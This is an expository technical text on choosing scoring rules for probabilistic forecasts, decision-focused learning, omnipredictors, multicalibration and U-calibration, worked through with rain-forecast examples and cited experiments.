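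The theorem also assumes that users can apply the best decision rule without effort. Gans cites a study by Nikhil Agarwal and colleagues in which radiologists received calibrated probabilities from an AI system, and many overrode confident predictions with less accurate judgments of their own. If a forecast takes more effort to use the more information it contains, a less informative model trained on the user's loss can serve such users better. But a neutral model with a simple display, such as "cover the site today", is often as easy to use, without reducing what the model learns.

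A modeller who accepts the whole argument still has to choose a score. Gans shows that, on their usual scales, the log score gives a stronger incentive to learn than the Brier score at every probability, because its curvature is at least 4 and the Brier score's is 2. But tripling the Brier score raises its curvature to 6, which is more than the log score's at 0.5 and less near 0 and 1, so neither score then gives the stronger incentive at every probability.

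### The case for building costs in

A restricted model fits some features of a distribution at the expense of others, so a user may want it to get the relevant ones right. In decision-focused learning, the modeller judges a forecast by the loss from the action it leads to. A delivery company, for example, would ignore errors in predicted travel times that don't change its choice of route.

The earlier rain model with two seasons shows how much this can help. Rain has probability 0.1 on summer days and 0.6 on winter days, but the model must make rain twice as probable on winter days as on summer days. The table gives the average daily costs for the builder, whose cut-off is 0.2, and for the concert organiser, whose cut-off is 0.4.

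| Forecasts | Summer | Winter | Builder's cost | Organiser's cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True probabilities | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| Brier fit | 0.26 | 0.52 | 0.65 | 0.55 |
| Log fit | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.55 |
| Decision-focused fit for the builder | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 1.05 |
| Log fit with weights 4 and 1, converted back | 0.15 | 0.57 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| Same fit without conversion | 0.42 | 0.84 | 0.40 (cut-off 0.5) | 1.30 |

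With either the Brier or the log fit, the builder covers the site all year. The decision-focused fit leads the builder to the right action in both seasons, although its winter probability is half the true one. No fit within this family serves both users. Any summer probability between 0.1 and 0.2 would work equally well for the builder, but the winter probability is then below 0.4, so the organiser goes ahead with winter concerts that should be cancelled.

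The weighted log fit does serve both after conversion, because dividing the odds by 4 changes the ratio between the seasons, which produces forecasts outside the original family. This result is lucky, but it shows that with a restricted model, weighting the errors and then removing the weights need not reproduce the unweighted fit.

Decision-focused training is also difficult to do with gradient descent, because a small change in the summer probability usually leaves the builder's actions unchanged and the slope of the decision loss is then zero. Modellers therefore replace the decision loss with a smoother one, which brings back some of the choice among scores.

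In *Optimal probabilistic forecasts*, Martin, Loaiza-Maya and colleagues (2020) examined when a model forecasts better if it is fitted with the same score used to evaluate it. They simulated financial returns and forecast each one with a normal distribution whose variance depended on the size of the previous return. They fitted the model to at least 1,000 returns with each of six scores, then evaluated 5,000 one-step-ahead forecasts with all six.

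When the model was correct, the choice of score made almost no difference. Martin and colleagues then generated returns with much heavier tails and longer periods of high volatility than the model allowed. The table shows four of the six scores. The tail scores are censored likelihood scores for the lowest or highest 10 per cent of returns.

| Score used for fitting | Log score | CRPS | Lower-tail score | Upper-tail score |
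|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log | **2.335** | 1.248 | 0.568 | 0.574 |
| CRPS | 2.452 | **1.233** | 0.625 | 0.654 |
| Lower tail | 2.752 | 2.120 | **0.520** | 0.960 |
| Upper tail | 2.736 | 2.093 | 0.957 | **0.513** |

On each score, the model fitted with that score does best. A user worried about large losses can improve the lower-tail score by about 8 per cent by fitting for that tail instead of using the log fit. But this makes the CRPS 70 per cent worse, and the model's forecasts of large gains are very poor.

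The advantage almost disappeared when Martin and colleagues fixed the model's mean at zero. The lower-tail fit had a lower-tail score of 0.565, compared with 0.568 for the log fit and 0.564 for the fit to the opposite tail. The true mean was zero in both experiments, so fixing it did not make the model less accurate. But it prevented the model from shifting its whole distribution towards the tail of interest, which was how the specialised fit had succeeded. Martin and colleagues conclude that matching the score to the purpose helps only if the model is flexible enough to produce what the score rewards. If it is, the gain increases as the model becomes more misspecified. For example, when they made the tails of the returns nearly normal, the gain in the lower-tail score fell from 0.048 to 0.001.

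Real users may find it hard to tell whether a tail fit has helped them. With the heaviest tails, it took about 20 forecasts to show that the two tail fits differed, but more than 1,500 (about six years of daily returns) to show that a tail fit beat the log fit in its own tail.

The log score did better when Martin and colleagues combined three simple models, none of them correct, and estimated the combination weights from 50 forecasts at a time. When the simulated errors were normal, the log fit had the best result under all six scores, including CRPS, where it scored 0.500 against 0.529 for the CRPS fit. Fitting to a tail score again gave better results on that score when the errors were strongly skewed, which no model in the combination could represent. On returns from the S&P 500 and an index of emerging markets, Martin and colleagues again found that fitting with the score used for evaluation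 helped, slightly more for single models than for combinations.

Newer results are similarly mixed. When Wessel and colleagues added the weighted CRPS to training, their wind-speed forecasts became more reliable for extreme winds, but all three models had a slightly worse CRPS and the linear model became less well calibrated overall. On the leaderboard of Landsgesell and colleagues, the fine-tuned TabPFN model that ranked best by CRPS had been tuned with a different score, the CRLS. A modeller can therefore train one model with the user's score and another with the log score, then compare them by the user's score on held-out data.

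### One model for many users

Retraining for each user is often impractical for a general-purpose model. Landsgesell and Knoll describe a conflict between a model that nobody modifies after its initial training and the need for a score that fits each use. They propose two ways out:

- fine-tune the model on the user's score when the user deploys it
- train the model from the start to accept a description of the desired score as an extra input

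Fine-tuning leaves each user with a separate model, and the gains in the reported experiments were small. It can also make a model less useful for other purposes. Gans discusses this for reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a language model to produce answers that people prefer and penalizes it for moving too far from the original model. In the ideal case, this training multiplies each answer's original probability by e^(r/λ) and rescales the results to sum to 1, where r is the answer's reward and λ is the strength of the penalty.

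This is the same operation as multiplying the probabilities of rain and no rain by 4 and 1. The tuned probabilities combine how likely an answer was with how much people like it, and someone who doesn't know the rewards cannot separate the two. If λ is small, the model gives nearly all its probability to the answer with the highest reward, which may not suit a user with other priorities. Gans instead proposes keeping the original model, generating several answers and selecting one by the user's own criteria. His proof assumes that the selector always finds the best possible answer. If users can generate only a few answers, training the preferences into the model may work better.

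One model could serve many scores if it took an extra input, such as the exponent β of the energy score. During training, the developers would vary β from task to task and score each forecast with that task's β. A user would later supply the β that suits their loss. Landsgesell and Knoll doubt that this would extend to arbitrary scores, because there are infinitely many families of them and the model can be trained on only a few.

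For any input to such a model, which includes the rows of a user's table, the same distribution minimises the expected value of every strictly proper score over the training tasks. That distribution averages over all the processes that could have produced the table, so even a very short table has a single best forecast. A perfect network would therefore give the same forecast whichever score was requested. If a real network's forecasts change with the score, the reason is limited capacity or incomplete training, and each forecast is a different approximation to the same distribution.

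If the user's request contains cost weights instead of a strictly proper score, even a perfect network would report 0.2 to one user and 0.5 to another. Both reports still come from one underlying distribution, which anyone who knows the weights can recover. When an imperfect network gives different forecasts for two strictly proper scores, the forecasts cannot be converted back to a single distribution in this way.

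Using different forecasts for different decisions can guarantee a loss. Suppose the model gives a summer day a 0.26 chance of rain under the Brier score and a 0.25 chance under the log score. Someone who trusts both numbers would pay 26 cents for a bet that returns $1 if it rains and sell the same bet for 25 cents, losing a cent whatever the weather. To avoid this, the user has to pick one forecast for all decisions, and therefore one score. The differences can still serve as a warning, because if the forecasts for a particular day vary widely with the requested score, at least some of them must be far from the correct answer. Close agreement proves little, since all the forecasts may share the same error.

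## Forecasts with guarantees for every loss in a class

Training a separate model for each loss leaves users with forecasts that contradict each other. *Omnipredictors* (Gopalan, Kalai and colleagues, 2021) proposed training a single predictor for a whole class of losses. Each user applies a fixed transformation suited to their own loss, such as "cover the site if the forecast exceeds 0.2", without looking at the training data. The resulting decisions must be nearly as good for that loss as those of the best rule in a comparison class, such as all rules based on a barometer.

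### Two users of the same forecasts

Suppose a forecaster gives rain a probability of 0.1 on 50 days, 0.4 on 30 days and 0.8 on 20 days. It rains on 5, 12 and 16 of those days respectively, so the forecasts are perfectly calibrated. The builder from the previous section loses 1 by covering the site needlessly and 4 by leaving it open on a wet day, so he covers it when the forecast exceeds 0.2. A farmer loses 3 by delaying the harvest needlessly and 2 by harvesting in the rain, so she delays only when the forecast exceeds 0.6. The table gives their total losses, with the action each takes in bold.

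| Forecast | Builder covers | Builder leaves open | Farmer delays | Farmer harvests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 (50 days) | 45 | **20** | 135 | **10** |
| 0.4 (30 days) | **18** | 48 | 54 | **24** |
| 0.8 (20 days) | **4** | 64 | **12** | 32 |

In every row, the action in bold has the lower loss, so neither user can gain by relabelling the forecasts, for example by treating every 0.4 as 0.7. The same is true for any other loss. A share p of the days with a forecast of p are wet, so the best action for someone who believes p is also the best single action for those days in hindsight.

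Announcing the overall frequency of rain every day, here 0.33, is also perfectly calibrated, but it does not distinguish one day from another, as in Brier's example of ten forecasts. Again, neither user can gain by relabelling the forecast, but the builder's total loss rises from 42 to 67 and the farmer's from 46 to 66. If the barometer was falling on exactly the 20 days originally given a forecast of 0.8, a farmer who ignored the constant forecast and delayed only on those days would have lost just 46.

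### What an omnipredictor has to match

Omniprediction rules out this failure. Let ℓ(y, t) be a user's loss from action t when the outcome is y, and let a rule c turn the information x available on a day into an action c(x). Given a class of losses L and a class of rules C, a predictor f is an (L, C, δ)-omnipredictor if every loss ℓ in L has a transformation k such that

E[ℓ(y, k(f(x)))] ≤ E[ℓ(y, c(x))] + δ for every rule c in C.

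The transformation depends on the loss but not on the data. It normally picks the action that would be best if the forecast were the true probability. The true probability given x satisfies the definition with δ = 0 for all losses and all rules, but it is usually impossible to learn.

In the example, let C contain three rules: always act, never act, and act only when the barometer is falling.

| Forecasts | Builder's loss | Farmer's loss |
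|---|---|---|
| 0.33 every day | 67 | 66 |
| 0.8 if the barometer is falling, otherwise 0.2125 | 67 | 46 |
| 0.1, 0.4 or 0.8 | 42 | 46 |
| Best rule in C | 67 | 46 |

The constant forecast fails for the farmer. The forecast in the second row matches the best rule for each user, so it is an omnipredictor for their two losses. But it does not separate the days with a 0.1 chance of rain from those with a 0.4 chance, and the builder loses 25 more than with the three-valued forecast. An omnipredictor only has to do at least as well as the best rule in C for each loss, so it need not recover the true distribution.

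### Why multicalibration is enough

Gopalan and colleagues obtain omnipredictors from multicalibration, which Hébert-Johnson and colleagues introduced in 2018 as a fairness requirement that forecasts be calibrated overall and within each of many overlapping groups of people. Gopalan and colleagues restate this as a condition on covariance. In their version, each forecast equals the share of wet days among the days that receive it. The forecasts are multicalibrated up to α if, for every rule c in C, the covariance between c(x) and rain among days with the same forecast has an average size of at most α.

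Let c be 1 when the barometer is falling and 0 otherwise. Under the constant forecast, the covariance is 0.16 − 0.20 × 0.33 = 0.094, so the barometer provides information that the forecast does not use. Under the second forecast in the table, c is the same on all days with the same forecast, so the covariance is zero.

If the loss is convex in the action and changes by at most B when the action changes by 1, the theorem guarantees δ = 2αB. If the builder can cover a share t of the site, the loss is 4(1 − t) on a wet day and t on a dry one, so B is 4. With α = 0.01, the builder loses at most 0.08 a day more than under the best rule in C.

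The proof compares the omnipredictor with any rule c on the days that have the same forecast p:

1. Replace the rule's actions on wet days by their average, and do the same for dry days. Because the loss is convex, the average loss cannot rise. (Nobody could follow this new rule, since it requires knowing the weather.)
2. Replace both averages by the rule's average action over all these days. The covariance equals p times the gap between the wet-day average and the overall average, and also 1 − p times the gap for dry days. Each replacement therefore adds at most B times the size of the covariance, which comes to 2αB in total once we average over all forecasts.
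3. The rule now takes the same action on all these days. A share p of them are wet, so no constant action does better than the one that is best for someone who believes p.

Omniprediction removes the disagreement between scores that arises with restricted models by letting the predictor leave the restricted family. The earlier rain model had to make rain exactly twice as probable in winter as in summer, and the best member of that family depended on the score. If C includes a rule that depends on the season, no perfectly multicalibrated predictor can give a summer day and a winter day the same forecast, because season and rain would then covary among the days with that forecast. With no other information, its forecasts must be 0.1 in summer and 0.6 in winter, which the rain model could not produce.

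The algorithm finds such a predictor by repeatedly looking for a rule in C that still covaries with the outcome. It needs a "weak agnostic learner", a procedure that finds a rule slightly better than guessing whenever a fairly good one exists. With one, the running time is polynomial in 1/α, but an efficient learner may be hard to find if C is complicated.

### Which losses the guarantee covers

A multicalibrated forecast can miss patterns that a simple rule outside C would catch. Suppose three weather signs are each present on half of all days, independently, and it rains exactly when an even number of them are present. No weighted sum of the signs covaries with rain, so a constant forecast of 0.5 is perfectly multicalibrated for all weighted sums. Yet someone who expects rain when at least two signs are present is right on three-quarters of days, while a user of the constant forecast is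 right on only half. This rule is outside C because it applies a threshold to a weighted sum, and C contains only the sums themselves. Gopalan and colleagues use the same example to show that the theorem can fail for losses that are not convex, because the threshold can be part of such a loss.

A later argument does without convexity. *Loss Minimization through the Lens of Outcome Indistinguishability* (2022) compares actual losses with simulated ones, which we get by drawing each outcome from the forecast:

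actual loss with the forecast ≈ simulated loss with the forecast ≤ simulated loss of c ≈ actual loss of c.

The inequality in the middle holds because the user takes the best action for someone who believes the forecast. As *From Pseudorandomness to Multi-Group Fairness and Back* (2023) explains, the two approximations need only calibration and multiaccuracy. For multiaccuracy, the average of

(y − f(x)) × (ℓ(1, c(x)) − ℓ(0, c(x)))

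must be close to zero for every loss in L and every rule in C. In the example with three signs, let a wrong prediction cost 1. This average is then −0.25 for the rule that expects rain when at least two signs are present, so the constant forecast fails. The price of the weaker condition is that the modeller has to know the class of losses during training, whereas multicalibration requires only the class of rules.

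The log score is unbounded, but the original theorem still covers it if the rules in C produce log-odds. The loss from log-odds t is log(1 + e^(−t)) on a wet day and log(1 + e^t) on a dry one, and its slope never exceeds 1. If the rules produce probabilities, the slope is unbounded near 0 and 1. Gopalan and colleagues handle a similar problem with another loss by restricting the actions to an interval. For the log score, keeping probabilities between ε and 1 − ε gives a δ of about 2α/ε + ε. With α = 0.0001, the best choice of ε makes δ about 0.028, compared with 0.0004 for the Brier score.

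A user may care about only some days. If the builder works only in winter, C must also contain rules that apply only in winter, and the guarantee weakens as those days become rarer. If the rules take values between 0 and 1 and the season covers a tenth of the year, the bound on α becomes 20 times larger.

### How much data an omnipredictor needs

Multicalibration guarantees more than omniprediction requires, and it needs more data. According to *Optimal Deterministic Multicalibration and Omniprediction* (Noarov and Roth, 2026), reaching an error of ε takes about 1/ε³ examples for multicalibration and about 1/ε² for omniprediction, ignoring logarithmic factors and the complexity of the classes. Reducing the error from 0.1 to 0.01 therefore takes about 1,000 times as much data for multicalibration and about 100 times as much for omniprediction.

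The difference comes from how errors add up. A calibrated predictor has to be right separately at each of roughly 1/ε possible forecasts. A user with a threshold of 0.2 only needs to know whether the forecast is above 0.2, so errors at forecasts of 0.3 and 0.5 can cancel. *Omniprediction with the Minimum Number of Linear Scores* (2026) proves that the dependence on 1/ε² is unavoidable in the settings it studies.

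Until recently, the methods that achieved these rates for general losses gave random forecasts, so two identical patients could receive different probabilities. Drawing the random numbers once and reusing them can make the forecasts miscalibrated. Suppose there are two equally common kinds of day, one on which it never rains and one on which it always does. On dry days, a forecaster gives a 1/3 chance of rain with probability 2/3, and a 2/3 chance otherwise. On wet days, the probabilities are reversed. These forecasts are perfectly calibrated. But if each kind of day is permanently assigned one of the two forecasts, the average calibration error is at least 1/6.

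Noarov and Roth solve this by first estimating a range for the true probability in each situation. The range is narrow for situations that occur often in the data, and their algorithm keeps the random forecasts near that range. Fixing the random numbers then does little harm. Earlier methods without randomness needed about 1/ε⁶ examples for multicalibration, and one bound for omniprediction included a 1/ε¹⁰ term. *Sample-Efficient Omniprediction for Proper Losses* (2025) had already avoided both randomness and multicalibration, but only for proper losses.

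The number of examples known to be enough rises steeply with the number of possible outcomes, k. *Simultaneous Blackwell Approachability and Applications to Multiclass Omniprediction* (Hu, Tian and Yang, 2026) gives a method that needs about 1/ε^(k+1) examples for an error of ε and allows infinitely many comparison rules. For an error of 0.1, this is about 10,000 examples with three outcomes and 100 billion with ten. The bound may be higher than necessary, since for two outcomes it gives 1/ε³ when 1/ε² is enough.

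For amounts such as rainfall, Gopalan and colleagues divide the range into narrow buckets and treat each bucket as a separate outcome. Suppose rainfall is rescaled to between 0 and 1 and B is 1. With buckets of width 0.01, the part of the error due to imperfect multicalibration grows from 2α to 100α. Keeping it at 0.01 requires an α of 0.0001 instead of 0.005. The loss also has to change gradually with the amount of rain, so the guarantee doesn't cover a flood manager whose loss jumps when the water overtops a wall.

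### Sequential forecasts for an unknown user

These results assume that future days come from the same distribution as the training data. Kleinberg, Paes Leme and colleagues (2023), in *U-Calibration*, drop this assumption and allow any sequence of wet and dry days. In return, they compare the forecaster only with someone who announces the overall frequency of rain, β, every day. In this literature, "regret" means the extra loss over T days compared with that constant forecast:

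Σ S(p_t, y_t) − Σ S(β, y_t).

The U-calibration error is the largest regret under any proper score whose losses lie between −1 and 1. If this error grows more slowly than T, every user with a bounded loss eventually does at least about as well on average as with the constant forecast.

A good Brier score does not guarantee this. Suppose it rains on 50 of 100 days, and a forecaster always says 0 or 1 and is right on 80 per cent of both the wet and the dry days. The average Brier score is 0.20, compared with 0.25 for a constant forecast of 0.5. A client loses 1 by protecting needlessly and 9 by failing to protect on a wet day. If the client trusts the constant forecast, they always protect and lose 50 in total. If they trust the 0-or-1 forecasts, they lose 100, of which 10 comes from false alarms and 90 from missed rain. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that no single bounded proper score can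 rule out failures of this kind.

For yes-or-no events, a forecaster who wants to protect every client need only consider clients with a single threshold. As Schervish's theorem suggests, the concave curve of any proper score is a weighted sum of tent-shaped curves, one for each threshold, plus a straight line that does not affect regret. If the losses lie between −1 and 1, the slope of the curve stays between −2 and 2, so it falls by at most 4 in total. The slope of each tent falls by 2, so the weights add up to at most 2. The regret under any such score is therefore at most twice the largest regret of any threshold client.

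The forecaster must use some randomness. If the forecasts were predictable, the weather could be dry whenever the forecast is at least 0.5 and wet otherwise, and a client with a threshold of 0.5 would be wrong every day. Kleinberg and colleagues' algorithm, ForecastHedge, draws each forecast from a distribution around the frequency of rain so far. The distribution is chosen so that each threshold client protects with the same probability as if they were using Hedge, a standard learning algorithm that gradually favours whichever action has done better.

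The table compares the resulting rate with the bounds for full calibration that were known in 2023. The last column ignores constant factors.

| Guarantee | Growth of total error | Error per day after a million days |
|---|---|---|
| U-calibration | √T | 0.001 |
| Full calibration, lower bound | T^0.528 | 0.0015 |
| Full calibration, known method | T^(2/3) | 0.01 |

The √T rate is the best possible for the hardest losses, but some other losses allow lower regret. Under the Brier score, a forecaster who repeats the frequency so far has a regret of only about log T. *Toward Simultaneously Optimal Regret in U-Calibration* (Frongillo, Luo and colleagues, 2026) shows that ForecastHedge does much worse. Even if it never rains, ForecastHedge has at least a 12 per cent chance of announcing certain rain on nearly every one of the first √T days. Over a million days, this adds at least 119 to the total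 Brier score.

Their own algorithm adds less noise at the start and reduces it more slowly. For yes-or-no events, the noise on day t has a variance of about 1/t, so the variances over T days sum to about log T. The algorithm's regret is about √T for every bounded proper score and log T for smooth ones such as the Brier score. The log T rate also holds for density power scores with α between 1 and 2. The guarantee doesn't cover the log score, which is unbounded. Under ForecastHedge, the expected log loss would be infinite, because that algorithm sometimes forecasts exactly 0 or 1.

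### What full calibration adds

Users can sometimes gain by relabelling forecasts that have low U-calibration error. Suppose it rains every day in the first half of a long record and never in the second. A forecaster who reports the frequency of rain so far will say 1 throughout the first half, then decline gradually towards 0.5. Kleinberg and colleagues show that, as the record lengthens, these forecasts do exactly as well as a constant 0.5 under every bounded proper score. But a user who treated every forecast below 1 as 0 would have made almost no mistakes.

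Full calibration prevents this. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that no user with utilities between −1 and 1 can gain more than four times the total calibration error by changing actions in this way. Badly calibrated forecasts always leave some user with a substantial gain. Kleinberg and colleagues think this protection matters most when the outcome depends on someone who responds to the user's actions, such as an opponent in a game, and see no obvious benefit for weather forecasts.

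Protection against relabelling has since turned out to be easier to achieve than full calibration. Frongillo and colleagues cite a 2024 result by Hu and Wu that a forecaster of yes-or-no events can limit every user's gain from relabelling to about √T. The lower bound for calibration error is higher, but the two results are compatible because calibration error adds up the absolute errors of the forecasts, and many small errors can have a large total without giving any one user much to gain.

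### More than two outcomes

With three or more outcomes, checking each probability separately is not enough. In an example from Kleinberg and colleagues, adapted here to the weather, days are equally often dry, lightly wet and heavily wet. The probabilities for each type of weather are perfectly calibrated on their own. But on one day in nine, the forecast is (2/3, 1/3, 0), and on all of those days there is light rain. A grower decides whether to protect seedlings, with these payoffs:

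| | Dry | Light rain | Heavy rain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protect | 3 | 6 | 5 |
| Do not protect | 5 | 3 | 0 |

Given the forecast (2/3, 1/3, 0), the grower expects 4 from protecting the seedlings and 4.33 from not protecting them, so the grower leaves them uncovered and receives 3 instead of 6. On all other days the grower protects them. Someone who relied on the long-run frequencies would protect them every day, so the forecasts only do harm.

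U-calibration for K outcomes has to consider such users directly. Kleinberg and colleagues prove a regret bound of about K√T, and *Optimal Multiclass U-Calibration Error and Beyond* (2024) improves this to √(KT), the best possible in the worst case. Existing methods for full calibration guarantee only T^(K/(K+1)). With ten outcomes and a million days, ignoring constants, the guaranteed error per day is 0.003 for U-calibration and 0.28 for full calibration. Both U-calibration guarantees hold for each score separately, on average over the forecaster's random draws, so they do not cover a score that someone picks after seeing those draws.

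*Calibrating Predictions to Decisions* (2021) instead proposes decision calibration, which considers only users with a limited number of actions. Roughly, on the days when a user would choose a given action, the average forecast must match how often each outcome occurs. The grower's forecasts fail this test because they give dry weather a two-in-three chance on the days without protection, and none of those days are dry. A constant forecast of the long-run frequencies passes, so decision calibration, like ordinary calibration, does not ensure that forecasts are informative.

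Full calibration needs an amount of data that grows exponentially with the number of outcomes, and decision calibration avoids this. However, *On Computationally Efficient Multi-Class Calibration* (2024) shows that decision calibration is computationally inefficient even for users with two actions. The paper also studies users who only ask whether the outcome belongs to some set, such as "any rain".

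Experiments on real data have tested parts of this programme. Gopalan and colleagues cite studies and practical applications in which multicalibration improved accuracy for varied populations, but these did not aim to serve a large class of losses at once. *Reconciling Model Multiplicity for Downstream Decision Making* (2024) studied models that disagree about individual cases, and measured the losses of users with ten possible actions. Decision calibration followed by a further correction, ReDCal, reduced the Brier score more than the other methods, and ReDCal also lowered the decision loss further. Part of this comparison used the same data as the corrections. The baselines were other calibration methods, not models trained separately for each user's loss.
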